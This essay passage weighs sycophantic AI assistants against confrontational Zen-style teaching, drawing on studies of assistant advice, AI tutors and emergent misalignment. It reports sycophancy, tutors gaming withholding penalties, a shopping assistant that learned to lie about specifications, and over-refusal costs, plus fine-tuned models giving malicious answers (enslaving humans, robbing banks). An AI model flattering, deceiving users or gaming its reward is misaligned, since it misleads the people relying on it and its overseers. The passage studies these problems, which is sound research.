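In the experiments, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant. Those who had the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the relationship, and more eager to use the assistant again. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that there were 2,405 participants and that willingness to apologise or settle the conflict fell by up to 28% after one interaction. Participants also rated the sycophantic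 assistant as more trustworthy and more helpful, so a developer who trained on those ratings would reward the version that made people less willing to apologise.

The researchers also tested a neutral, machine-like tone, and it made no difference. The endorsement, rather than the friendliness around it, seems to have caused the problem, so making an assistant colder would not have solved it.

### Three weeks with three versions

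A single conversation is a poor test of a teacher. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for three weeks as part of five studies with 3,075 participants. They instructed the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to be either sycophantic, supporting the user's views, or neutral, offering several perspectives without taking sides. Two of the studies added a challenging version that questioned the user's reasoning and gave counterarguments. All versions had the same instructions about tone, so the researchers varied the challenge without adding harshness.

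Language models lean towards sycophancy, so the researchers used a second step to remove any validating language left in the neutral replies.

In the first study, 228 people described a personal problem and rated what kind of support they would want. They wanted much more emotional support and recognition from someone close to them than from an AI system, but wanted information equally from both. In the second, 391 people discussed their problem with the sycophantic or the neutral version. They rated the sycophantic one higher on the two kinds of support that people in the first study had wanted mainly from someone close to them, emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and recognition (0.73), but no higher on information. In the third, 592 people were asked to imagine discussing the same problem with a friend, partner or relative afterwards. Those who had used the sycophantic version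 expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (0.18) and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26).

In the three-week trial, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three versions or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations with it, mostly about things they might be doing unwisely, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. By the end, people with the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They were also a little less satisfied with their real social life than people with the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people.

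These effects are small, and several that the researchers looked for did not appear. The sycophantic version did not make people less intellectually humble than the neutral one did, or lead them to rate themselves further above the average person. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments on political discussions that did find inflated self-ratings. In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more. This is hard to reconcile with the *Science* results, though blaming someone is different from refusing to apologise to them.

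The challenging version matters most for a comparison with Chan, and its results were not encouraging. People who used it felt less understood than those who used the sycophantic version, found the conversations less helpful, felt less good afterward, and were less inclined to follow the advice. They were also less certain of their views, which may have been good if those views were unwise. The two groups did not differ in emotional well-being. The paper compares the challenging version only with the sycophantic one, so it doesn't show whether challenge helped people more than neutrality did. It also doesn't show whether anyone made a better decision.

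The dropout results are more favourable to the challenging version. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the versions, so three weeks of counterarguments did not drive people away. But the researchers paid participants, including a $10 bonus for finishing, and ordinary users don't have that reason to come back.

In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each version, without labels, and then chose the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic version was
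 chosen by 54.6%, who tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. The reported test statistic implies that between 20% and 25% chose the challenging version, and these people tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

So a fair number of people will choose to be challenged when they can compare styles, but preference training could easily train away their preference. If a developer turned these choices into rewards with the formula above and the same penalty weight of 0.1, a model that began by using the three styles equally often would end up using the sycophantic one more than 99.9% of the time. A developer could instead let each user choose a style, but most of the participants would have chosen the sycophantic one. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice is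 unlikely to be enough.

### The assistant and the Chan teacher

Huangbo judged Linji's answers and nobody in the monastery judged Huangbo's, whereas users judge an assistant's answers. Both arrangements can hide mistakes. A master can blame his mistakes on the student's capacity, and a developer who relies on ratings never learns when a reply that people enjoyed harmed them. People can also give low ratings to something that helps them, as when Harvard physics students learned more in the classes they rated lower.

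Most ratings of assistants come within seconds of the reply, which makes the problem worse. Linji would surely have rated Huangbo badly on the day he decided to leave, and well after he had seen Dayu. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction addresses this, but waiting may not be enough, because users who never learn how better advice would have helped them have no reason to lower their ratings. In the three-week trial, people continued to find the sycophantic version more helpful than the others, and increasingly felt that it understood them.

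A teacher in a monastery could also know a lot about a student before refusing him anything. Linji had been on the mountain for three years, and the head monk had watched him and spoken up for him. An assistant usually has only the text of one conversation, written by someone with an interest in looking reasonable. It can't see the user's face or hear his voice, which may be what Linji and Cuiwei relied on when they judged Longya. Developers can let the assistant store facts about the user from earlier conversations, but OpenAI found that in some cases this memory made sycophancy worse. If training rewards agreement, a model that knows more about a person can tailor its agreement to him more precisely. Not all Chan teachers waited to know their students, however. Linji claimed to judge people as soon as they spoke, and he hit some of them at what seems to have been their first meeting.

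*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares flattery by machines with flattery by people, and its points also apply to frustration. A courtier and a king have fixed roles and a shared history, which limit what the courtier can say. A user may treat an assistant as an expert, a colleague and a confidant within one conversation, and neither side has any lasting commitment. Du and colleagues add that people expect an assistant to defer to them because it is providing a service. A monk seeking entry to a monastery did not expect the teacher to defer to him.

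The lack of a lasting relationship is a serious obstacle to deliberately frustrating users. When Huangbo's blows failed, he sent Linji to another teacher, Dayu. A user who gets an unhelpful answer can close the window, and nobody will refer him elsewhere. The developer may see only that he gave a thumbs-down or stopped coming back. Since OpenAI also tests how much people use a new version, his absence would count against the reply that frustrated him.

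Du and colleagues also point out that other people often witness human flattery, whereas an assistant flatters in private. Several famous Chan exchanges had witnesses, and in one, an onlooker reminded Ding to bow. But Joshu Sasaki's students met him alone, and an assistant that frustrated people would also do so in private.

When confrontational teaching failed, a Chan master rarely had to answer for it. Rujing asked his monks for forgiveness, but the Zen Studies Society kept Eido Shimano for more than four decades. An assistant can't take responsibility in any useful sense, so the company has to. OpenAI took responsibility for the April update and replaced the model everywhere in about a day, which no religious community could do with a bad teacher. But a bad teacher reaches a few hundred students, while OpenAI said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

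### The case for approval

Developers should still pay attention to what users like. Most people who ask an assistant something want an answer, and an assistant that replies with a riddle to someone who needs a recipe or a corrected invoice has done the job badly. Even after April 2025, when OpenAI had good reason to distrust thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, it wrote that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. An assistant that discounted complaints because it believed frustration is good for people would mostly be discounting complaints about errors, delays and misunderstood questions.

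A reply can also please someone without misleading him. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic only if (1) the user has signalled a belief, a preference or a view of himself, (2) the reply moves towards it, and (3) the move makes the reply a worse guide to the truth, for example by leaving out a needed correction. Warmth, empathy and honest agreement don't meet the third condition. The warm reply to the panicking speaker in Lambert's example clearly doesn't meet it either, because it comforts him, gives him a sensible plan and is at least as honest as the blunt reply.

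This definition removes much of the apparent conflict between approval and honesty, but applying it requires a judge who can tell when a correction was needed. Li and colleagues have tried it on only 48 examples so far. People will disagree about what needs correcting in questions about how to live, and a company that overrules its users on those questions is claiming an ability like Linji's to see what people lack.

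Users' reactions also helped to end the April episode. OpenAI says that user feedback was among the signals it watched that weekend, and complaints helped to expose within days a problem that thumbs ratings had helped to cause. Written complaints can include reasons, which a thumbs rating does not, and they probably came from people who had seen the model's effect on several conversations.

Approval training also protects users because their objections always count against the reply, whether or not they are right. In Sasaki's circle, a woman's objection could be taken as a sign of the strong ego that his treatment was supposed to cure. Developers who wanted an assistant to frustrate users for their benefit would have to weaken this protection for some replies, and would need a way to decide which ones.

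## Can an assistant be trained to withhold and challenge when that helps?

Mathematics is the easiest subject in which to try this, because the developer of an AI tutor can test the student afterwards. If the reward is based on the test result instead of the student's approval, a reply that annoys the student can still earn a high reward, provided the student does better on the test.

### Rewarding what the student can do

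Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor on this principle with 10,000 mathematics problems. A second language model played the student. The two models talked for up to 16 turns, and then the student model attempted the problem several times. Other models acted as judges, and rejected a conversation if the tutor had given the answer away or had been unhelpful in some other way. The reward was

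share of correct attempts − λ, with λ subtracted only if a judge rejected the conversation

The researchers choose the penalty λ for telling the student the answer. Suppose the student model solves a problem 90% of the time when the tutor tells it the answer and 50% of the time when the tutor gives hints. Without a penalty, telling earns a reward of 0.9 and hinting earns 0.5, so training favours telling. With a penalty of 0.75, telling earns only 0.15. If λ is above 1, telling always earns less than hinting, as long as the judges notice it.

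| Penalty (λ) | Rise in the student model's success rate | Conversations in which the tutor gave the answer away |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

With the highest penalty, the tutor gave away far fewer answers than before training and still helped the student model more. So developers can train a fairly small model to withhold answers. The judges also checked for an encouraging tone, so the tutor had no incentive to be harsh. But a higher penalty didn't always reduce the number of answers given away (the tutor gave away more at λ = 1 than at 0.75), and tutors with a low penalty found ways around it, such as breaking a problem down until the student only had to add 2 and 3.

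The test itself was weak because the student model attempted the same problem again with the whole conversation still visible, so it could score well by copying. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) prevented this in *The Assistance Dilemma*. (Kapur developed productive failure.) They tested the student model on a new problem with the same structure and let it see only its own side of the conversation.

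They also measured a student model's improvement as a share of the most it could have gained. A student model that went from 40% to 55% had gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 0.25. A tutor that made a factual error or gave away the solution received a fixed penalty, however well the student model did.

Although copying no longer helped, the tutor still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations without the penalties, compared with 31% with them. The student model gained almost the same amount either way (0.23 and 0.25).

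This result weakens the hope that a good enough reward will teach an assistant when to withhold. The tutor withheld because the researchers penalised it for telling. Research on human students supported the penalty, but the simulated student hardly benefited. The training can therefore produce a tutor that withholds, but it hasn't taught the tutor when withholding helps.

Macina and colleagues did find that the penalties improved the tutor in other ways. A separate model that scores teaching scored the tutor's replies higher than a human teacher's 78% of the time with the penalties and 65% without. Those scores reflect an opinion about what good teaching is, though, and the comparison used only one training run of each version.

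The reward also changed how the tutor taught. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% of the tutor's moves to 21.8%, although the reward didn't explicitly include them. Explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%. But the tutor stopped asking students to work on their own. Working alone helps students over several problems, and the tutor was rewarded at the end of a conversation about only one. Whatever good Guishan's refusal did took years to show, so it would have been scored as a failure under this reward.

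### What a simulated student can't teach

A language model playing a student doesn't get discouraged or close the window, so it can't teach a tutor to notice when a real student is about to give up. Nor can anyone check what it remembers a month later. The measured rate of giving answers away also depends heavily on the set-up. Without training as a tutor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave away answers in 29.3% of conversations in the 2025 experiments and 93% in the 2026 experiments.

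Researchers are trying to make the simulations more realistic. *StudentSim* (2026) trained a simulated student on records of real students, then used it to train a chess tutor. The tutor saw a real student's wrong move, offered guidance, and earned a reward if the simulated student then chose a better move. This worked better than having a leading general model, GPT-5.4, play the student, but the researchers present it only as a proof of concept. *PEARL* (2026) uses a judge model that considers the simulated student's understanding and scores the tutor on emotional support as well as on accuracy and withholding answers. A tutor trained this way may become more considerate, but the judge's score for emotional support is still a guess about how a person would feel.

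Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on AI tutors in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* and found many evaluations of teaching style but far fewer of human learning. There was especially little evidence on whether students could apply what they had learned to new problems or remember it later. The studies with people suggest that AI tutors can help, but the results depend on how the tutor teaches, how much the student engages and how researchers measure learning.

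### Asking for the rating later

Most requests for advice don't come with a test, but a developer can wait to ask for a rating until the user has seen the results of the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with a shopping assistant in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). A customer might want a television with 8K resolution, for example, but only the assistant could see the specifications. An assistant trained on ratings from the end of the conversation learned to claim that televisions had 8K when they didn't. As training went on, customers' satisfaction rose while their actual results got worse.

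Waiting for real purchases would be slow and would expose real people to bad advice, so the researchers had another language model simulate what the customer would buy and then find out. The rating came after this simulation, and during training a model gave the ratings too. An immediate rating is partly a prediction of how things will turn out, and an assistant can make that prediction more favorable by what it says. But saying that a television has 8K doesn't change what the simulated customer finds after buying it, so the assistant gains nothing by lying about it.

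They then tested both assistants on 200 people across ten shopping scenarios. Immediately after the conversation, people rated the usual version 3.74 out of 5 and the hindsight version 3.69. Once they had learned whether the product met their needs, they rated the usual version 2.65 and the hindsight version 3.71. People regretted their decision 64% of the time with the usual version and 23% with the hindsight version. The researchers also scored each decision, giving 0 for buying nothing, −1 for an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on its price. The usual version's customers averaged −0.16, which on this measure is worse than buying nothing, and the hindsight version's customers averaged 0.43.

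The immediate ratings would thus have narrowly picked the worse assistant. Xiangyan's opinion of Guishan also depended on when he gave it.

The shopper's second opinion is more trustworthy than Xiangyan's because the shopper has learned a fact about a television. A developer could try to simulate a student's progress with and without an explanation, but the model running the simulation would need some source for what happens to frustrated students. If it relied on Chan literature, which records few failures, it would predict too many awakenings. Hindsight training also did little to reduce sycophancy outside the shopping setting. On a standard test where lower is better, the model scored 0.685 before any of this training and 0.667 after hindsight training.

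A more serious objection is that people can come to endorse bad treatment. The mathematical argument for hindsight training assumes that the user has fixed preferences and learns only how well the outcome satisfied them. But a teacher can change what a student wants. Hori's gratitude for his beatings may come partly from the monks around him, who called them kindness, and some people in Joshu Sasaki's circle accepted sexual abuse as teaching. An assistant trained on ratings given later could get high ones by helping people or by gradually persuading them that whatever it did had helped, and the ratings wouldn't show which.

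Late ratings also leave out the people who quit. Suppose an assistant drives away 60 of its first 100 users, and the other 40 later give it an average of 4.5 out of 5. The developer sees only the 4.5. If those who left would each have given it a 1, the average across all 100 would be 2.4.

A developer can reduce both problems by asking users at the start what they want to be able to do, checking later whether they can do it, and counting everyone who left. The developer also needs a comparison group of users who were simply given the answer, which Chan masters didn't have. Liang and colleagues could trust their late ratings mainly because they had also scored the decisions without relying on anyone's opinion.

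### Telling the assistant to push back

Companies can also put the desired behaviour into written instructions. In July 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, which instructs the assistant to ask questions and give hints rather than finished answers. Google and Anthropic introduced similar modes that year. Users choose whether to turn the mode on, so the assistant never has to decide for them that they would benefit from struggling. But a student who gets stuck can switch it off just when struggling might have helped.

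OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, also tells them not to flatter users or always agree with them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, accepts that people will rely on Claude for some things if they would endorse this on reflection. Someone who asks for code may just want the code, but someone who has said he wants to learn programming should get a different kind of help. This distinction is sensible, but it too relies on what people would endorse, so it is open to the objection about gratitude above. However, a user can at least state his goal before the help begins.

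A norm doesn't guarantee the behaviour. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's own measurement of sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. A classifier assessed whether Claude pushed back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It rated 9% of all the conversations as sycophantic, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude did worst on spirituality, the subject closest to a Chan teacher's. These figures count only the times Claude was too agreeable. To judge whether it challenges people when that helps, we would also need to know how often it pushed back at someone who needed support.

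In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, Sarkar (2024) of Microsoft Research proposes that the assistant in ordinary office software should act as a provocateur as well as a helper. *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024) describes the concern behind this proposal, which is that people will stop thinking critically and defer to whatever the software produces. A provocateur would show them opposing views, risks and alternatives. *It makes you think* (2025) defines a provocation more narrowly, as a prompt meant to induce critical thinking in work where AI help puts such thinking at risk.

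Unlike Guishan, Sarkar's provocateur gives the user the help he asked for, along with a reason to doubt it, so he loses only a few seconds of reading if the provocation is misjudged. The provocation may also be easy to ignore. *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* leaves open when an assistant should provoke, how, and in what form. Linji's sorting of students by capacity left much the same questions open.

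A simpler instruction targets how the user phrases his message. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, took 40 debatable yes-or-no questions and wrote each in eleven ways. One question was whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. Other versions stated this as a fact, as something the user believed, or as something he was convinced of. The researchers gave all 440 messages to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had two models score the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy, but replies to statements showed more, and it increased as the user sounded more certain.

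Dubois and colleagues then told the assistant to restate a user's claim as a question before answering it. This reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. On their statistical scale, where lower means less sycophantic, replies scored 1.13 without special instructions, 0.51 with the instruction not to be sycophantic, and 0.16 when the assistant restated the claim as a question. The score fell to −0.55 when a separate model did the restating, so that the assistant saw only the question.

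The trick works by removing information about the person. A Chan teacher was supposed to answer the student rather than his question, but this assistant becomes more honest when it answers the question and ignores how strongly the user feels about it. That is fine for a debatable opinion about couples. It may be a bad idea when someone's certainty is the most worrying part of the message, such as when he is convinced he should stop taking his medication. Dubois and colleagues warn that restating could alter a user's meaning in medical and mental health conversations, and suggest exceptions where people want reassurance. They tested single replies to artificial messages and did not test whether anybody made a better decision. Most replies also scored low to begin with (the median was 1).

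One could also instruct an assistant to talk like a Zen master, and chatbots such as Roshibot already imitate one. Xinghua was unimpressed when his monks learned to shout like Linji. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether talking to such a chatbot helps anyone.

### What happened in schools

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known trial of a tutor that withholds answers, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes how nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practised mathematics in one of three ways. Some used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and was instructed to give hints rather than answers. The rest had no AI help and used resources such as their textbooks.

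*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that, during practice, students did 48% better with GPT Base and 127% better with GPT Tutor than the textbook group. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. Bastani and colleagues think these students had used GPT Base as a crutch. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss.

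A developer who looked only at the practice sessions would have called GPT Base a success. But the trial is weaker evidence for withholding than it may seem. GPT Tutor mostly prevented the damage GPT Base did, which doesn't show that it taught students more than a textbook would. GPT Tutor also had the teachers' input, so we can't credit the hints with the whole difference.

A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026), a program trained by reinforcement learning decided when people could use an AI assistant. These people scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on a later test than people who could use it all the time, and judged their own knowledge more accurately. But they did no better than people who never had the assistant. Each comparison involved only about 70 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. On this evidence, withholding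 help protects people from the harm that constant help can do, but we don't yet know whether it leaves them better off than having no assistant.

The largest recent trial tested a way of matching tasks to students. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. Every student had an AI tutor instructed not to give an answer until the student had made a substantial effort. The researchers randomly gave half of the students practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard, and the other half problems that an algorithm chose for them. In a written exam without AI, the second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, so its average student did better than about 56% of the fixed-order group. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants, mainly because it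 excludes students who dropped out or whom the researchers suspected of cheating. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

Both groups had a tutor that withheld answers, so this trial can't show whether withholding helped. It does show that a program can learn enough about students to choose better problems for them.

### Knowing who needs the answer

Linji said he could size up a visitor as soon as the visitor opened his mouth, but the Taipei algorithm needed much more evidence. It estimated a student's starting level, the highest level he could reach, and how fast he was learning. It tracked many possible combinations of these and gave more weight to those that fit what the student did next. Then it simulated several sequences of problems and assigned the first problem from the best one.

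A language model supplied some of the evidence by reading the student's messages and code edits. A student is probably trying to understand two commands if he asks how they differ, but probably not if he keeps asking for the answer. If he only changes the spacing in his code, he hasn't made a serious attempt. Chung and colleagues found this kind of evidence more informative than the usual measures.

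This was a favourable case because the algorithm had months of records, a program that marked each solution, and only four levels of difficulty to choose from. An assistant asked about someone's marriage has far less information, and can't tell whether the person has thought about it for a year or ten minutes unless they say so. Even in tutoring, Adak and colleagues found little evidence that AI systems successfully adapt their help to a learner's state.

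The error rate matters a great deal because most people who ask for an answer probably need one. Suppose 1,000 people ask, and 100 of them would be better off working it out themselves. An assistant correctly refuses 80 of those 100 but also refuses 180 of the other 900. Only 31% of its 260 refusals are right, even though it judged 80% of each group correctly.

Whether 31% is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong refusal does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should refuse only when it is at least 75% sure. If it gives a hint first and the answer on request, a mistake might do only a quarter as much harm as a success does good, and 20% would be enough. So an assistant that can't read people well may still have good reason to offer a hint, but not to refuse outright as Daowu did.

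The Taipei tutor's rule about effort is a sensible way to avoid some of the guessing. As with Confucius's three corners, the lesson continues only if the student does some of the work. The rule can still fail. In one exchange, a student said he had no idea how to start. When he later asked for the answer, the tutor asked what he had tried. The student may have been lazy or completely lost.

Asking the user whether he wants the answer or a hint would be simpler and less presumptuous. His reply would also show the assistant what he is trying to do, which is hard to infer from a request for working code. Asking probably wouldn't spoil the exercise, since the students whose instructor explained the purpose of active learning seem to have come to like it more.

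But users may not know what would help them, just as the Harvard physics students didn't. Chung and colleagues point out that students often lack the skills to regulate their own learning. Asking students when they are stuck is also a bad idea, because they will naturally want the answer. A developer could instead let them choose at the start of a course how hard the assistant should make them work before it gives the answer. Applicants to a Rinzai monastery make a similar choice at the gate.

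The student still needs a way out if he has chosen badly. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students in which the AI must not give answers and must follow clear rules for safety and for escalating problems. Such rules could give a struggling user someone else to turn to, as Linji turned to Dayu.

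## Would such training also produce or excuse harshness?

Xinghua's monks picked up shouting from their teachers and then shouted in the corridors, where it helped no one. An assistant trained to challenge people could likewise become harsh in conversations where nobody needed it. People around Joshu Sasaki explained away abuse as beneficial treatment, and a company could explain away an assistant's insults the same way, whatever had caused them.

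### From insecure code to bank robbery

Researchers have studied the first danger as emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow task then behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) discovered this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. *Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier account of the experiment, reports that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of questions, while the original model gave none. A model fine-tuned on the same requests with secure code did not behave this way.

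In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025; ICLR 2026), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, cars and other everyday subjects. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example in which a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly. Ordinary GPT-4o listed freelance work first, while a version trained on wrong advice about car maintenance listed robbing a bank first.

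To find out why, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a program that splits a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a certain kind of text. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They then strengthened or weakened these features while the model answered questions, and identified the ten that most influenced misalignment. The most influential one responded to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

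Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from the text it first trains on. It can produce bad car advice by playing a character who would give such advice, and that character has other habits too.

Several of the other nine features should worry anyone who wants an assistant to talk like Linji. Most had to do with sarcasm, and one responded to scathing reviews. Strengthening any of them also made GPT-4o more misaligned. Scathing and harmful speech may therefore be closely connected inside the model, so that training one partly trains the other. But strengthening a feature directly is a crude intervention, and the researchers didn't fine-tune a model on criticism that was both scathing and correct. The models they fine-tuned on correct advice did not become misaligned.

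Bad behaviour can spread even if a model has no bad examples to copy. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, it became misaligned and sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. Similarly, if a tutor were trained on students' test results and insults happened to raise the scores, training would reinforce the insults even if nobody had shown the tutor one.

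Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for similar features in four open models they had fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Features for a mocking tone and for manipulation became more active, while features for empathetic language and crisis response became less active. The researchers chose these by hand from a larger set, most of which had no obvious connection with safety, and they did not test how the models treated people in crisis. Even so, a developer who notices that an assistant has started mocking people should also check whether it still recognises when someone is desperate.

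### How far it spreads

Models vary widely in how easily training on a narrow task makes them misaligned more broadly. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found this emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Those two learned the task before they became misaligned, so a developer could stop the training in between.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets that can cause emergent misalignment, and measured abusive content separately from other bad behaviour. They expressed each change as a share of the largest possible increase:

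(rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

For example, a rise from 10% to 40% counts as 0.33. On average, abusive content rose by 0.64 in Ministral-3-14B, 0.31 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.05 in Gemma-4-31B, and did not rise in Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also became less capable, which may account for part of its score, and the fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen's unusual architecture.

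Sycophancy also increased in most of the models, including by 0.44 in Ministral. These are averages over many fine-tuned versions, so they don't show that any single version both insulted and flattered people. But they give developers no reason to assume a ruder assistant will be less sycophantic.

The damage is often easy to repair. OpenAI brought the model trained on insecure code back to 0% misalignment with 120 examples of secure code. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways to prevent the damage during training. The best was to mix in general examples, chosen by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predicted them. Either remedy might also weaken the behaviour the developer wanted to teach, so someone training a blunt tutor would have to check for that.

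### A model that learned to swear

Most of these models learned from wrong or harmful answers, whereas a Linji-like assistant would give good answers unpleasantly. The closest test appears in a 2025 forum post, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, by a self-funded researcher who writes as megasilverfist.

The researcher had a model write short explanations of topics taken from Wikipedia titles. A second model rewrote them with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models then screened the results and rejected any that added speculation or were hostile to the reader. About 2,000 passed. The researcher fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, on these and another copy on the original, polite explanations.

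The swearing model answered the questions from the insecure-code experiment in character as a person who swears a lot. Its answers were less coherent than before, and often selfish or opinionated. Asked how it would rule the world, it tended to propose left-wing policies such as a global minimum wage. It told a bored user not to be a coward about it and then offered to help. A few answers were much worse, including one in which the model demanded help tracking down a woman who had left.

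The researcher read the 75 answers that an automatic judge had rated worst and considered 10 clearly malicious and 2 merely selfish. The model sounded like an ordinary unpleasant person, without the exaggerated villainy that models trained on insecure code can show. The comparison model gave no malicious answers.

The insult to the bored user is the most relevant result, because the screening was supposed to remove hostility towards readers. The model apparently learned to swear and also picked up some of the rudeness that often goes with swearing. If so, a developer who trained an assistant to be blunt might also make it contemptuous, even after removing contempt from the examples.

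This is weak evidence. One person ran the experiment on one small model and did most of the judging, with relatives checking ten of the verdicts. In a later note, *megasilverfist's Shortform*, the researcher reports that training on profanity and other kinds of bad training seem to change models' internals in different directions, but acknowledges that nearly all of this comes from single training runs. Bostock (2025), in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, produced emergent misalignment by training on harmless answers that mentioned excrement, so breaking a norm of polite conversation may be enough to cause it. No larger experiment with correct but rude or severe answers seems to have appeared since.

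Training models to be warm also has drawbacks. Earlier research found that fine-tuning them for warmth made them less reliable about facts and more sycophantic. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that it also makes them easier to misuse, and propose giving the model a less agreeable character during fine-tuning. A disagreeable character can still be civil. In the three-week trial, the challenging assistant had the same instructions about tone as the sycophantic one, so a developer can ask for more disagreement without asking for coldness.

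### Good advice in the wrong place

Withholding could also spread to contexts where it is inappropriate, without any rudeness. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four open models on answers that were appropriate in their original context. For example, models that learned to recommend keeping research data so that other scientists could repeat the work then recommended keeping mobile app users' private data. The rate of bad answers to such privacy questions was 0.2% to 2.4% before the training and 11.9% to 31.2% after it.

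An assistant could make the same kind of mistake with Guishan's refusal. It might learn to withhold answers from students who want to learn mathematics, and then, when a parent asks for the correct dose of a medicine, ask what he already knows. Bakman and colleagues didn't test withholding, but general tests of alignment mostly missed the problems they did test. Adding good answers from the affected subject reliably fixed those problems, while adding general safety examples didn't, even when they outnumbered the training examples four to one. These results suggest that a developer would have to guess where refusing to explain would be dangerous, and train the assistant to answer plainly there.

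### Rewarding the gain without the insult

A developer can also try to separate challenge from harshness in the reward. Suppose one program estimates how much a reply will help the user later, and another estimates how hostile it is. Suppose also that an insulting challenge helps slightly more than a plain one, perhaps because people pay more attention to it. The trials of confrontational counselling give little reason to expect even this small advantage.

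| Reply | Later gain | Hostility | Gain − 0.1 × hostility | Gain − hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain challenge | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.295 | 0.25 |
| Insulting challenge | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Agreement | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the developer rewards gain alone, the insult scores higher than the plain challenge. If the developer subtracts a tenth of the hostility score, the plain challenge scores higher, 0.295 to 0.26, and users gain only 0.02 less than they would from the insult.

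A small lead may not be enough, though. Consistent with the account of approval, this example uses the same training formula and the same weight of 0.1 on moving away from the starting model. If the model began by using the two challenges equally often, a lead of 0.035 would still leave it choosing the insult 41% of the time. Subtracting the whole hostility score would cut this to about 0.5%.

But the heavier penalty makes scoring errors more harmful. Suppose the hostility program misclassifies disagreement as rudeness and gives the plain challenge 0.50. Under the light penalty, the plain challenge earns 0.25 and the insult narrowly beats it. Under the heavy penalty, it earns −0.20 and simple agreement scores highest, so the training would reward flattery instead of the honest criticism the developer wanted.

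Automatic judges do make mistakes like this. In the profanity experiment, a judge scored a harmless but heavily profane description of the Svalbard seed vault 10 out of 100 for alignment. The researcher changed the judge and told it to ignore tone, but it still marked down some harmless swearing. A judge can also miss contempt in polite language. If the model learned to word its insult so that the hostility score fell to 0.10, the insult would earn 0.31 under the light penalty and win again.

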